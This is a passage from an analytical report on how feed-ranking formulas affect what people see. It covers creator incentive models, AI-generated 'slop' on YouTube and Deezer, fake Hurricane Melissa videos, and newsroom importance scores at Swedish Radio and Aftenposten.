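In the model, the quality of what people see falls if the platform makes tricks more expensive, for example by keeping its ranking formula secret so that creators have to work out how to exploit it. No creator will spend more than 1 on an item, because that is all the platform's recommendation is worth. When tricks are free, creators can spend all of that on quality. When each unit of tricks costs 0.5, the most expensive item worth making has 1 unit of tricks, which leaves only 0.5 for quality. The average quality of the items people see drops from 0.67 to 0.28.

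Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms may improve quality by publishing their metrics, since creators would waste less effort discovering them. This supports X's decision to publish its weights, though nobody has shown that posts on X improved as a result.

The conclusion also depends on tricks taking less effort than quality to produce engagement. If the effort they require in the example rose above 1, creators would stop using them and average quality would return to 0.67, leaving users much better off. A moderate penalty can therefore be worse than either none or a severe one. X's rule against posts that fish for replies works differently, because it denies such posts credit for the responses they attract. If a trick no longer raises the ranking score, creators have no reason to use it, however little effort it takes.

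When users differ widely, engagement ranking can produce poor results even if tricks take creators no effort. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case in which each creator must target one group of users. With ten groups, the average quality people see is at most 0.1 under engagement ranking, compared with 0.67 under ranking by quality, because each creator expects only a small audience and so invests little. In a version of this case with enough groups, ranking by engagement even produces less engagement than ranking by quality. A platform that cares only about advertising revenue could therefore have reason to reward quality, if it could measure it.

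The paper's evidence from a real platform is weaker than its mathematics. Immorlica and colleagues used survey data that Milli and colleagues had collected from 1,730 Twitter users. They measured a tweet's quality by its number of likes and its use of tricks by how angry its author seemed to readers. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. A like is also a form of engagement, so the correlation could just mean that angry tweets attract likes.

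The model has no term for importance. Quality in the model means any effort that benefits users, so a creator could win with a superbly made video about a trivial subject.

### What ranking teaches people to post

Creators in the model know the rules from the start, but real creators learn them by watching what happens to their posts. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking rewards some messages, so people who post learn "what travels", and the information available to everyone gradually changes.

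This could reconcile the differing results of the feed experiments on X, Facebook and Instagram, which tested whether a feed changes its readers. Clementson points out that short-term effects on readers could be mixed even while ranking seriously damaged the supply of information. The Facebook and Instagram users who moved to a chronological feed still saw posts by people who had spent years learning what the ranked feed rewarded.

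Clementson's article is a commentary, so it offers an explanation to test. The Polish party that told Facebook it had become more negative after the 2018 change seems to fit the learning Clementson describes, but this rests on the party's own report. A better test would follow the same accounts before and after a platform changed its ranking weights for everyone in one country, and compare them with similar accounts in a country where the weights stayed the same. If Clementson is right, posts from the accounts in the first country would change over the following months even if their owners' opinions did not.

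### AI clips in a new account's feed

Video generators make this kind of learning much faster, because a creator can try dozens of ideas in the time it once took to film one. MPR News (2025) describes a series of AI-generated clips in which a kitten rides a blimp made of pancakes or swims in a pool of gummy bears. One clip had more than 2 million views. Jason Koebler, a co-founder of the technology news site 404 Media, told MPR News that the point of such videos is "to basically win the algorithmic lottery".

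Taken literally, the model of Immorlica and colleagues implies that people should see better content when tricks take less effort. But two of its assumptions fit AI video poorly. The model assumes a fixed number of creators who each make one item, whereas a person with a video generator can publish any number. More competition makes each item less likely to win, so creators have less reason to put effort into it. In the example where tricks take no effort, average quality falls from 0.67 with two creators to 0.53 with ten. The model also assumes that users can judge an item before they accept it, which people can't do when they mistake a fabricated video of a flood for a real one.

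The most often quoted measurement of AI video in a feed comes from the *AI Slop Report* by Kapwing, a video-editing company. Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 Shorts it received. Of these, 104 (21 percent) were AI-generated, and 165 (33 percent) were "brainrot", which Kapwing defines as compulsive, nonsensical, low-quality video. The two figures overlap because brainrot is often made with AI. The first 16 Shorts included neither.

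The Daily Dot's *Make it stop* reported the result as 20 percent of YouTube videos, but the figure was 21 percent of one new account's feed, and people with a viewing history may see much more or less. Kapwing acknowledges that only Google can tell whether the algorithm favours these clips or draws from a pool that is full of them. The audits of news on TikTok had the same problem.

Kapwing also examined the top 100 channels in each country, using data from October 2025. The Daily Dot reports that 278 of the about 15,000 channels published only AI "slop" (careless, mass-produced AI content). These were less than 2 percent of the channels, but together they had 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers.

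The most viewed channel was Bandar Apna Dost, which is Indian and shows a realistic monkey in human situations. It had 2.07 billion views across just over 500 videos, or roughly 4 million per video. Kapwing estimates that the channel could earn $4.25 million a year, but Kapwing calculated this by multiplying views by an average advertising rate and assuming that YouTube pays the channel. View counts also overstate attention when a feed plays videos automatically, because people may swipe away almost at once.

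These clips probably displace very little news. In the German TikTok viewing histories, established news outlets supplied about 1 percent of videos. If AI clips made up 21 percent of such a feed and everything else shrank in proportion, news would fall from 1 percent to 0.79 percent. A person who watched 500 videos would lose about one news report and about a hundred other videos, most of them entertainment. Attention to important subjects would fall further if people who might have looked for news kept watching these clips instead, but Kapwing's count doesn't measure this.

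Some AI spectacle deals with serious subjects. *Examining AI-generated historical narratives and their reception* (2026) describes a TikTok trend for clips that show historical events from the viewpoint of someone living through them. One set during the Black Death had 4.4 million likes and about 21,000 comments. The Black Death was among the deadliest events in history, so anyone measuring attention by topic would count the clip as attention to an important subject, whether or not its details were accurate. In January 2026 a group of German memorial sites asked platforms to act against AI content that trivialises and sensationalises the Holocaust.

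### Hurricane Melissa

Fabricated footage matters most in an emergency, when people need accurate information quickly. Hurricane Melissa, a Category 5 storm, approached Jamaica in late October 2025, about four weeks after OpenAI's video generator Sora went live. According to PBS's *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media* (2025), one viral video showed four sharks in a hotel's flooded swimming pool and another showed Kingston's airport in ruins, but neither event happened. These and other fakes got millions of views on X, TikTok and Instagram.

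The news agency AFP found dozens of AI-generated fakes before Hurricane Melissa arrived, most with Sora's watermark, according to The Standard's *AI generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica*. Some showed dramatic newscasts or severe flooding. Others showed what looked like local people partying, boating and jet skiing, and these may have been more dangerous because they made the storm seem less of a threat. TikTok removed at least two dozen videos, and officials urged people to rely on verified sources, according to The Weather Network's *Fake AI storm images overwhelm feeds, burying real Hurricane Melissa updates*.

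The Standard and The Weather Network both report that the fakes drew attention away from safety information. This is plausible, but neither says how many views the official warnings received or how many of the fakes' viewers were in Jamaica. Someone in Ohio who watched a fake instead of an evacuation notice for Kingston was in no danger, so the harm depends on what people in the storm's path saw and whether they were also warned by radio, text message or a neighbour.

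Posts by the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones about the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 received 408 million views on X, more than information from ten key emergency response outlets, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The posts falsely claimed that the federal disaster agency was confiscating food and that the fires were a globalist plot. This comparison concerns false claims in posts, not AI footage. Even a perfect ranking would not give Jones and the official sources equal numbers of views, because he has a large national audience, while an evacuation order is useful to a few districts.

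Measuring importance by topic can miss failures like these. A hurricane that threatens a whole country is important, and the fake shark videos drew a great deal of attention to it. A study that compared attention with importance across topics could conclude that the ranking had worked well, even though invented footage competed with forecasts and shelter addresses within that topic. Detecting this failure requires measuring accuracy as well as importance.

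Other emergencies have produced the same kind of footage since then:

- In March 2026 Çıtak (2026), in *Fake satellite imagery and AI war clips reach hundreds of millions*, reported on fabricated images of the war in Iran, including missiles striking Tel Aviv and Dubai's tallest building in flames. They spread widely even after people had identified them as synthetic.
- In July Vargas (2026), in *AI’s latest problem is deepfake disaster content for farming engagement*, described AI-generated and recycled videos of disasters in Venezuela and China.
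- In September Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) warned of viral AI-made posts announcing severe weather in one American state or another.

The recycled videos show that old footage with a new caption can mislead people about a disaster without any use of AI. The invented weather alerts imitate the posts that an importance-based ranking would be meant to promote, so a system that looked only for words such as "evacuate" would rank them at the top. People who have seen several false alerts may also pay less attention to a real one.

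### AI feeds, labels and payments

While some parts of these companies removed AI fakes, others made AI video easier to produce. Meta's app for its AI assistant opens on Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos. In *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, Dorn (2025) found a breakdancing mouse with 1,000 likes, followed by a tidal wave, a waving cat and Jesus handing out fish. The tidal wave is harmless in a feed where everyone knows the videos are artificial, but it could pass for news on another platform during a storm.

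Google put Veo 3, its own video generator, into YouTube Shorts. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand AI slop, argues that TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram have also paid for slop through programmes that reward creators for popular content. Platforms have since introduced measures against slop. Pinterest offers filters for AI-generated images. TikTok has extended its automatic labelling and works with an industry coalition that records where a file came from. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, called managing AI slop a priority for 2026.

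Payment rules address the motive more directly. YouTube does not allow channels to earn advertising money from mass-produced or repetitive videos, and in July 2025 it renamed this rule "inauthentic content". The rule applies whether or not creators use AI. Mohan told Wired, in an interview quoted by Kapwing, that the proportion of AI in a video makes it neither better nor worse. This is reasonable as a view of quality, but YouTube must still decide which of 500 monkey videos are repetitive. A payment rule also has no effect on someone who posts a fake hurricane video for fun or for political reasons.

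One practical weakness of labels is that they are easily lost when someone copies a video. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit of search results on TikTok and Instagram, traced an AI-generated clip of an explosion to YouTube, where its maker had labelled it correctly. Other people reposted it as real footage from Iran, including on TikTok, where the copy the researchers found had no label. EBU Spotlight's *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa* found an unlabelled AI-generated video with almost half a million views. The journalists could identify it only because Google's detection tool, then open only to early testers, recognised a hidden watermark.

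A label doesn't change a video's place in the feed unless the ranking takes account of it. Most of the Melissa fakes that AFP found had a visible watermark, and many people watched them anyway. Filters that learn from users have another weakness because, as *Defective, Amplified, Contested* points out, liking or sharing an AI clip can lead the system to recommend more of them. The system may respond in the same way when someone shares the shark clips to warn friends that they are fake.

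### Deezer: half the uploads and few of the listeners

Music provides the best evidence that AI content can be abundant without capturing much attention. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), an announcement by the French streaming service Deezer, reports that the service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks every day. On peak days they make up more than half of all new music, yet AI tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams.

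People listen to even less AI music than that suggests. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and bots probably generated those streams, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). If 85 percent still applies, real listeners' streams of AI tracks make up between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams.

Listening has not grown noticeably with supply either. In April, Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reported almost 75,000 such tracks a day. By October the number had risen by about a fifth, while their reported share of streams was still 1 to 3 percent. The share could have doubled within that range, but even 3 percent is far below their share of uploads.

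Unlike YouTube with AI video, Deezer excludes every track that its detection tool identifies as AI-generated from algorithmic recommendations and its editors' playlists. It had excluded more than 42 million tracks by August 2026. Deezer credits these measures for AI tracks' low share of streams. It may be right, but its figures can't prove it, because they include no comparison group of listeners who were recommended AI tracks.

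Part of the gap between uploads and streams would exist under any ranking, because uploads are all new while streams are spread over decades of recorded music. Most new songs by unknown human musicians get few listeners too, so it would be fairer to compare AI tracks with human tracks uploaded on the same day. Deezer's count also misses any AI track that its tool fails to detect.

The sound of the music probably doesn't explain this, because 97 percent of people in a blind test could not tell AI-generated songs from a human-made one. The test was part of a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that Deezer commissioned. Many listeners object to AI music once they know what it is, and Deezer has labelled it since June 2025. In the same survey, 45 percent of streaming users said they would like to filter it out.

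Another difference is that music listeners often search for an artist or play an album they know, so a new track by an unknown artist doesn't interrupt them. Shorts viewers watch whatever the feed plays next, so the same number of AI uploads could get far more attention on YouTube than on Deezer, and the ranking has more influence over how much they get.

Even music that nobody hears can divert royalties from other artists. As Michigan Public explains, Spotify, Apple Music and several other services divide royalties according to each artist's share of total streams. If bots playing AI tracks made up 2 percent of streams on such a service and it failed to notice, the people who uploaded the tracks would receive 2 percent of the royalties. Deezer has found that people upload AI tracks mainly to collect royalties from fraudulent streams. It removes that incentive by excluding the fraudulent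 streams it detects from royalty payments.

Deezer plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that lets users remove AI music from their search results. The number of people who turn it on will show how many of the 45 percent who said they wanted a filter use one.

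## Newsrooms that put an importance score into the ranking

Editors at several Scandinavian newsrooms give each story a news value score, a rating of its importance, which goes into the formula that orders the front page or playlist. The score helps important stories rank higher, whereas Deezer keeps one kind of music out of its recommendations. Apple's editors picked a separate list and didn't change the algorithm's list.

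### Swedish Radio's points

Swedish Radio, the national public broadcaster, produces about 360 news clips a day. Its local newsrooms used to put these in order by hand, and a digital editor had to decide again and again which story should lead. Olle Zachrison (2020), in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*, describes the system that took over this job in September 2020, when Zachrison was the broadcaster's head of digital news development. Before publication, an editor rates each clip in three ways:

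| Rating | Levels or criteria |
|---|---|
| Magnitude | Extraordinary (dominates the day), large (exclusives, or news that concerns many people), standard, light |
| Public service values | Rarely covered places, voices of people affected, reporting on location, strong emotion, compelling audio, ideas that came from listeners |
| Life span | Short (a traffic jam), standard, long (an investigation) |

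The system turns the ratings into a score, which starts to fall as soon as the clip is published. A significant story with high public service values might start with 25 points, enough to lead the playlist on a normal day. A couple of hours later, a new clip with average ratings will overtake it.

Zachrison doesn't give the rate of decline, so the numbers in this example are invented. If scores fell by 3 points an hour, a 25-point story published at nine would have 16 points at noon, and an average clip published then with 18 points would rank above it. If a longer life span slowed the decline to 1 point an hour, the story would still have 22 points at noon and would rank above the clip.

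Only the magnitude rating comes close to measuring importance. According to Hamburg Media School's *Fünf Fragen an Olle Zachrison*, editors ask whether a story affects a lot of people, but also whether Swedish Radio was the first to report it, which hardly matters to the people affected. Most of the public service values describe how a reporter made the clip, so a moving report from a remote village could score well on them even if it was about a minor dispute between neighbours.

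The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024) describes an analysis of 32,600 clips in which those rated high for both news value and public service value had 30 to 40 percent more listening. This is encouraging, but the same ratings had put those clips near the top of the playlist, where any clip would get more listeners. Swedish Radio could separate the effect of position from that of the clips themselves by giving some clips a random position for a short time.

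Editors were also reluctant to use the whole scale. Zachrison reported that they rated most clips as "standard". If nearly every clip has the same rating, their order depends mainly on how new they are.

### Schibsted's scale from 1 to 5

In the spring of 2015, journalists at *Svenska Dagbladet*, a Stockholm newspaper owned by the Norwegian media group Schibsted, tried to agree on how to rate the news value of stories from 1 to 5. Fredric Karén, the paper's editor-in-chief, recalls that a 4 percent fall in the stock market got 3.5, a proposal by the prime minister for more security cameras in central Stockholm got 4.0, and the opening of a Strindberg play got 2.5. These ratings and an estimate of how long each story would stay relevant became the basic data for the algorithm that ran the front page.

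Schibsted's largest Norwegian newspaper, *Aftenposten*, built a similar system. Winsnes explains the reason in *Front Page Reinvented* using two typical readers. In a normal week, Anna visits 20 times, sees 300 headlines and reads 15 articles, while Frode visits twice, sees 15 headlines and reads one. If the front page changes slowly, Anna keeps seeing the same stories, but if it changes quickly, Frode misses the most important ones. *Aftenposten* wanted the new page to show important stories to everyone who had not yet seen them, so a story's position could depend on whether the reader had seen it as well as on its age.

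*Aftenposten*'s formula combined news value, lifetime and publication time with personal relevance, traffic and success in selling subscriptions. Winsnes reports up to 10 percent more engagement, measured by stories read from the front page, and a 2 percent rise in the rate at which visitors subscribed. The whole page changed at once, so these gains can't be attributed to the importance ratings.

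It is less clear how much the ratings count. Schibsted (2023) maintains that they have significant weight, so that people who mainly read about football still get news of an invasion of Ukraine at the top of the page. The weights that *Aftenposten* used at about that time, which Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, published, suggest a smaller role:

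ranking score = 0.50 × popularity + 0.25 × recency + 0.25 × performance

Each component runs from 0 to 100. Popularity is based on recent clicks, and performance is based on the article's click-through rate on the front page. The news value that journalists assign is part of the recency component, along with the time of publication. Three-quarters of the score comes from engagement.

A new report on failing pensions that scores 20 for popularity, 100 for recency and 30 for performance would get 42.5 points. A celebrity divorce that scores 80, 40 and 70 would get 67.5, even though the pension report has the highest possible score for recency, the only component that includes importance.

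At *Aftenposten*, editors chose the first four articles on the page by hand and placed three or four more further down. They also chose which articles the algorithm could use. News of an invasion would probably have reached football fans mainly because an editor put it at the top.

### Two experiments with live readers

Holzleitner and colleagues, some of whom work at Schibsted, tested the effect of adding a fourth component to *Aftenposten*'s ranking score, a prediction of each reader's interest based on what similar readers had clicked. The new component made up 20 percent of the score, and the other three fell to 40, 20 and 20 percent. The test ran for 34 days from November 30, 2023, with about 58,000 subscribers randomly divided between the old and new rankings. The figures cover only articles that the algorithm placed on the mobile front page.

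| | Existing ranking | With 20% personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Articles shown per reader | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| Clicks per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Click-through rate | 52.4% | 60.1% |
| Clicks abandoned almost at once | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Share of clicks on the most popular articles | 87.6% | 84.0% |

The click-through rate rose by almost 15 percent, mostly because readers scrolled past 12 percent fewer articles. They clicked only about 1 percent more, so personalisation helped them find something to read sooner but barely changed how much they read. It also spread exposure more evenly across the newspaper's sections.

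The experiment did not test the importance score. If anything, the score counted for less, because the weight of the component containing news value fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Holzleitner and colleagues treat variety and lower popularity as signs of journalistic value, but less popular articles can also be less important. The wider mix might have brought more readers to either the pension report or an article about running shoes.

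By 2025, *Aftenposten* had extended the personalised ranking to over 90 percent of front-page positions, with the top three still under manual control, according to The Fix's *How Norway's Aftenposten reinvented its homepage with AI-powered personalization* (2025). Subscribers' click-through rate on the personalised positions had risen by about 25 percent in a year, compared with 4 percent the year before. Unlike the 2023 test, this compares two different years, so other changes may have contributed to the rise.

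*Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020) reports an earlier experiment that came closer to testing an editorial value directly, at the Dutch financial newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. The first study compared a month of recommendations for 115 readers with the editors' choices. Each reader's top five recommendations covered about 12 percent of the day's articles, while the editors' front page covered 30 percent. Across all 115 readers, the recommendations covered 77 percent. Personalisation therefore gave more articles an audience but showed each person a narrower selection. That suits a specialist report on shipping insurance, but not a story that everyone needs, which should be shown to every reader.

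The second study randomly assigned 1,108 volunteers to the usual recommendations or to a version that favoured newer articles, because the paper's staff considered timeliness important. It ran for ten days in late 2019 and used this formula:

new score = 0.5 × predicted interest + 0.5 × freshness

Lu and colleagues measured accuracy with a standard score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the articles people clicked are nearer the top of the list. The score fell from 0.547 to 0.534 in one part of the site and from 0.498 to 0.474 in another, and rose from 0.537 to 0.557 in a third. None of these differences was statistically significant.

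The newspaper made an editorial value half of the formula without a detectable loss, but the change was milder than "half" suggests. Freshness depended on the logarithm of the hours between the start of the test and an article's publication. Early in the test, an article published a day later than another gained about 0.03 in freshness. By the ninth day, the gain was about 0.003, so the formula hardly distinguished today's news from yesterday's. Readers of a financial paper also tend to want new articles, and might react differently to a formula that favoured important but dull ones.

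### Adding importance to the four videos

Neither experiment varied the weight of importance, but the invented videos from the discussion of YouTube show what such a change would involve. Suppose that an editor rates each video's importance from 0 to 5, and the system ranks them by this formula:

ranking score = expected watch seconds + 10 × importance

| Video | Expected watch seconds per exposure | Importance | Ranking score |
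|---|---|---|---|
| A: misleading thumbnail | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| B: explainer on flood risk | 12.0 | 3 | 42.0 |
| C: stunt | 38.4 | 0 | 38.4 |
| D: evacuation notice | 2.4 | 5 | 52.4 |

The evacuation notice moves from last place to first, and the explainer now ranks above the stunt. The second column shows that the top position now yields an expected 2.4 seconds of viewing instead of 38.4. The loss for the whole page would be smaller, since many people would scroll down and watch the stunt anyway.

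With a multiplier of 10, the platform will give up ten seconds of expected viewing for one point of importance. The notice ranks above the stunt only if the multiplier is more than 7.2, because 2.4 plus five times the multiplier must exceed 38.4. A company could therefore choose a multiplier of 5 and truthfully announce that its ranking takes importance into account, even though the stunt still ranks first.

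The result also depends on the rater. If a cautious editor gave the notice a 3, its score would be 32.4, and it would fall to third, behind the explainer and the stunt. The Swedish editors' habit of rating most clips as "standard" could have the same effect in a system like this.

### Editors, crowds, statistics or language models

Editors can rate a story within seconds of finishing it, and they know things that are not in the text, such as whether a minister has made the same promise before. But they also have blind spots, and Swedish Radio leaves the ratings to its local desks partly to avoid a bias towards the big cities. This works well for local playlists. In a national list, where stories from different desks compete, one desk may rate a story "large" that another would rate "standard".

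The *New York Times* has two ways of turning editors' judgement into numbers, according to Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024). Editors can rank the stories available for a part of the home page, or the system can infer importance from how long editors kept a story in a prominent position. The newspaper then combines the result with an algorithm that learns which stories engage which readers. Inferring importance saves work but preserves past mistakes, because a story that editors overlooked in the morning will have a low score in the afternoon.

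Readers could also rate stories, if they were asked how much each story matters to the public rather than whether they enjoyed it. A large and varied group might notice problems that journalists seldom experience, such as a change in disability benefits. But people have to read a story before they can rate it, and organised groups could vote for their own causes. Readers would also disagree about importance, since it is harder to judge than whether a video is political, and TikTok users could not always agree on that.

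Death tolls and other statistics on harm are harder to manipulate, but they usually arrive too late. An evacuation notice is most valuable before anyone has died. For emergencies, the number of people living in the danger zone would be a better measure, and authorities often know it in advance. No similar figure exists for a court ruling on privacy.

Language models can read every story as it arrives. YEP News' *The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)* describes a system that European public broadcasters use to score articles from 0 to 5 on four values: relevance across borders, attention to solutions, diversity of voices and depth of analysis. Editors can see the criteria behind each score and correct it, and their corrections help improve the system. Only relevance across borders is close to importance, and a flood that threatened a single valley would score low on it. The description includes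 no figures on how often editors agree with the scores.

Researchers could test a model as a rater by asking several editors to rate the same few hundred stories independently, then checking whether the model differs from the editors more than they differ from one another. The sample would need plenty of exceptional stories, because a model that rated every clip "standard" would be useless in an emergency but would still agree with Swedish Radio's editors most of the time on an ordinary day.

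### Objections to the score

The most common complaint is paternalism. At Canada's *Globe and Mail*, algorithms fill almost the whole home page, but editors always choose the top three stories. Sonali Verma, who led the personalisation work there, explained the policy in an interview for *Protecting public interest journalism while personalising the news* (Gartry, 2024), saying, "We don't care if you like them or not". A critic could fairly ask why an editor should overrule an adult's choice of reading.

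One answer is that the *Globe* takes only three places, and readers can scroll past them or buy another newspaper. Another is that every ranking reflects somebody's decision about what should count, and the public can at least criticise an editor's decision. Schibsted adds that a single popular front page also imposes one group's tastes on everyone else. Men in their fifties are the biggest group of readers at Norway's largest media houses, so a page that suits the average reader will tend to suit those men.

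These replies are strongest when a story concerns the reader's safety or when the reader's decisions affect other people. Gartry describes a Danish regional news organisation that showed public health information to everyone during the COVID-19 pandemic, whatever their interests. It is harder to justify promoting a Strindberg play to someone who has ignored the theatre pages for ten years. A newsroom can limit the problem by reserving the highest scores for matters with serious consequences and ranking everything else by the reader's interests.

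Importance scores may also favour official sources. A prime minister's proposal looks important before anyone has examined it, while a pattern of injuries in nursing homes looks like a few minor stories until a reporter connects them. The 4.0 for the security cameras in Stockholm is consistent with this, although one practice rating can't establish a bias. Swedish Radio's extra points for affected people and rarely covered places work against such a bias, but a clip can earn them by including people without raising the problem that matters most to them.

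Journalists adapt to a score as creators adapt to a feed. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), an ethnography of Swedish Radio between 2018 and 2023, found that reporters spent less time at their desks and used sound more creatively after the system arrived. It concluded that the main effects on the organisation came from the categories journalists had to fill in rather than from the automatic sorting. Zachrison was proud that the system got reporters out of the office. Torbjörn Rolandsson, whose 2023 dissertation examined the broadcaster's playlists, says managers also encouraged shorter clips with more appealing background sounds. Sound recorded on the street can improve a report, but it does not make the subject more important.

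Gartry reports that some of the digital editors felt the system was a "straitjacket", and that some got round it by pinning stories to the top or changing publication times to make them more visible. Such workarounds may correct a bad ranking or favour an editor's preferred story. Newsrooms can check for abuse because they record who gave each rating, but managers can use the same records to monitor their staff. *Managing Public Service*, another study of the Swedish project, found that the broadcaster used it to gather data on journalists' work.

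The last objection is that readers will leave. The *New York Times* guarantees some stories a minimum number of exposures before the algorithm takes over, and its data scientists acknowledge that higher minimums can reduce overall engagement, though they don't say by how much. The newspaper also has a gentler tool, which puts a story at the top and then moves it down at a speed editors choose, so the story can reach most regular visitors without occupying the best position all day.

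The Norwegian and Swedish figures contain no evidence that readers left, but none of them isolates the effect of the importance score. A newsroom could measure it by randomly assigning readers different multipliers for the score, such as 0, 5 and 10, for six months. It would record how many cancelled their subscriptions and how many knew about the period's main events. A small loss of clicks might be acceptable if many more people had heard about the pension reform, but it would be pointless if they had scrolled past the story.

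### Why a platform can't simply copy this

Having few stories makes the job possible, though not easy. The Danish organisation had editors set a lifetime for each article, so that a report on a traffic accident would expire when the road cleared. It also required at least half of some readers' recommendations to be local. It later abandoned the project, except for a newsletter. Jannie Møller Hartley, who studied the project, told Gartry that departments had worked in isolation and that the page loaded so slowly that it showed empty boxes.

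A platform would have far more items to rate than a newsroom. At one minute per clip, Swedish Radio's editors need a total of six hours a day to rate 360 clips, and dozens of newsrooms share that work. Schibsted contrasts the 80 or so articles that *Aftenposten*'s algorithm ranks with the 800 million videos on YouTube. Rating those videos at the same speed would take over 13 million hours, or more than 6,000 people working full-time for a year, and the videos uploaded in the meantime would still need rating.

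Newsrooms also rate stories that their own journalists have already checked. A platform's raters would have to decide whether an evacuation notice was real before giving it a 5. If the platform let people rate their own posts, people with something to sell would choose the top score, and the scores would be no more useful for ranking than if every post were rated "standard".

Importance also varies by place. An order to evacuate three villages deserves the highest score in those villages and a very low one 500 kilometres away. Swedish Radio deals with this through 26 local playlists, and Zachrison told Gartry that an emergency evacuation near the user would rate extremely high. A global platform would need data on where each user is and which places each post concerns.

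A platform could reduce the work by rating events instead of posts. A few dozen editors could score the several hundred most important events of the day, region by region, and software could match posts to those events. The editors would make about as many ratings as a large newsroom already handles. The software would still have to screen out fabrications such as the shark videos of Hurricane Melissa.

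## Re-ranking social feeds for something other than engagement

Researchers and platforms that have tried to change what social feeds optimise have mostly aimed to show users what they would want on reflection, promote better-quality posts, or reduce hostility between political parties. Few have tried to measure importance, as the Scandinavian newsrooms do. Any of the three more common aims could also make important posts rank higher, even dull ones, but only as a side effect.

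### When more use means less value

Ranking by engagement assumes that people use more of what they value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that assumes this with a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine, but the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the chips away.

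Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and treats the considered self's wishes as the user's real preferences. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive self moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the considered self decides, and it leaves once it has had enough. The probability that it still wants more after any given item is q. Each item costs the user time worth W. It also brings an average value of v, but only until the considered self has had enough. This gives:

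items per visit = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net value of a visit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

In the first formula, 1 ÷ (1 − q) is the number of items the user wanted, and p ÷ (1 − p) is the number the user saw after that. The table shows four invented cases in which v is 3 and W is 1.

| Feed | p | q | Items per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 19 |
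| Stronger impulsive pull | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| More that the user wants | 0.5 | 0.95 | 21 | 39 |
| Very strong impulsive pull | 0.96 | 0.9 | 34 | −4 |

The second and third feeds both nearly double the length of a visit, but one makes the user worse off and the other doubles the value. A platform that counted only the items viewed would regard both as successes. With the fourth feed, a visit leaves the user worse off than not visiting, so the considered self stops opening the app. A platform that kept increasing the impulsive pull would therefore see use rise until people suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users delete their accounts.

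The platform's only goal in this model is to make its users happy, and it fails because it misinterprets their behaviour, so better incentives alone would not solve the problem. But even a feed that perfectly served everyone's considered wishes could neglect important news. It would show more pension news to people who would rather read about pensions than watch stunts, but it would still show football to anyone who, after thinking it over, preferred that to a report on a dam above another town.

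### Finding what a few people value

A feed can also miss what people value by never showing it to them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a system that offers two items at a time, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items have an average value of 1 for everyone. Niche items have a high value for a small fraction of users and a value of −1 for the rest. If one user in a hundred values a niche item highly, the model sets its value to that user at 99, so that its average value across all users is zero.

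When enthusiasts are rare enough, the system gets the most engagement by never showing niche items, so it never identifies the enthusiasts. It could instead start by showing each user one item of each type and recording which they pick. Users who dislike niche items would then pick something 76 percent of the time, down from 84 percent. But 91 percent of them pass over the niche item the first time, and the system then shows them only popular items. For a platform that values future use almost as much as present use, starting with a mixture reduces engagement by 0.12 percent and raises the total value to users by 53 percent.

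Nearly all of that gain goes to the enthusiasts, and it is large because, in the model, the rarer they are, the more each one enjoys niche items. If one person in a thousand is an enthusiast, each enthusiast gets a value of 999. If rare tastes were no stronger than common ones, the gain would be much smaller. Simulations with a smoother spread of tastes gave a similar result, but only when few people valued the niche items.

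Such a feed would at least try showing an important but dull post, though perhaps only very briefly. If a parent in a hurry skipped a report on unsafe school buildings, the system would count this as evidence that the parent disliked such reports. That inference is reasonable for matters of taste, but a safety warning may deserve a second showing because the person ignored the first.

### Asking users and rating quality

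Platforms already use some signals other than engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. Participants discussed signals including quality scores, which rate a post regardless of who sees it; surveys about individual posts; and controls such as "see less like this".

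Five of the seven platforms used surveys about individual posts. Like YouTube, they have to predict most of the answers, and one platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between its predictions and people's answers. The wording of the question also matters, since people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets such a low bar that it does little to separate good posts from very good ones.

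Even these imperfect signals improved quality at Facebook. In a 15-day test in 2020, the company used predicted answers to the question "worth your time" to help rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. In 2022 it tested a model that predicted dislikes from feedback such as clicking the X in a post's corner. Survey ratings of whether posts helped people understand political issues rose by 3.9 percent, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10 percent.

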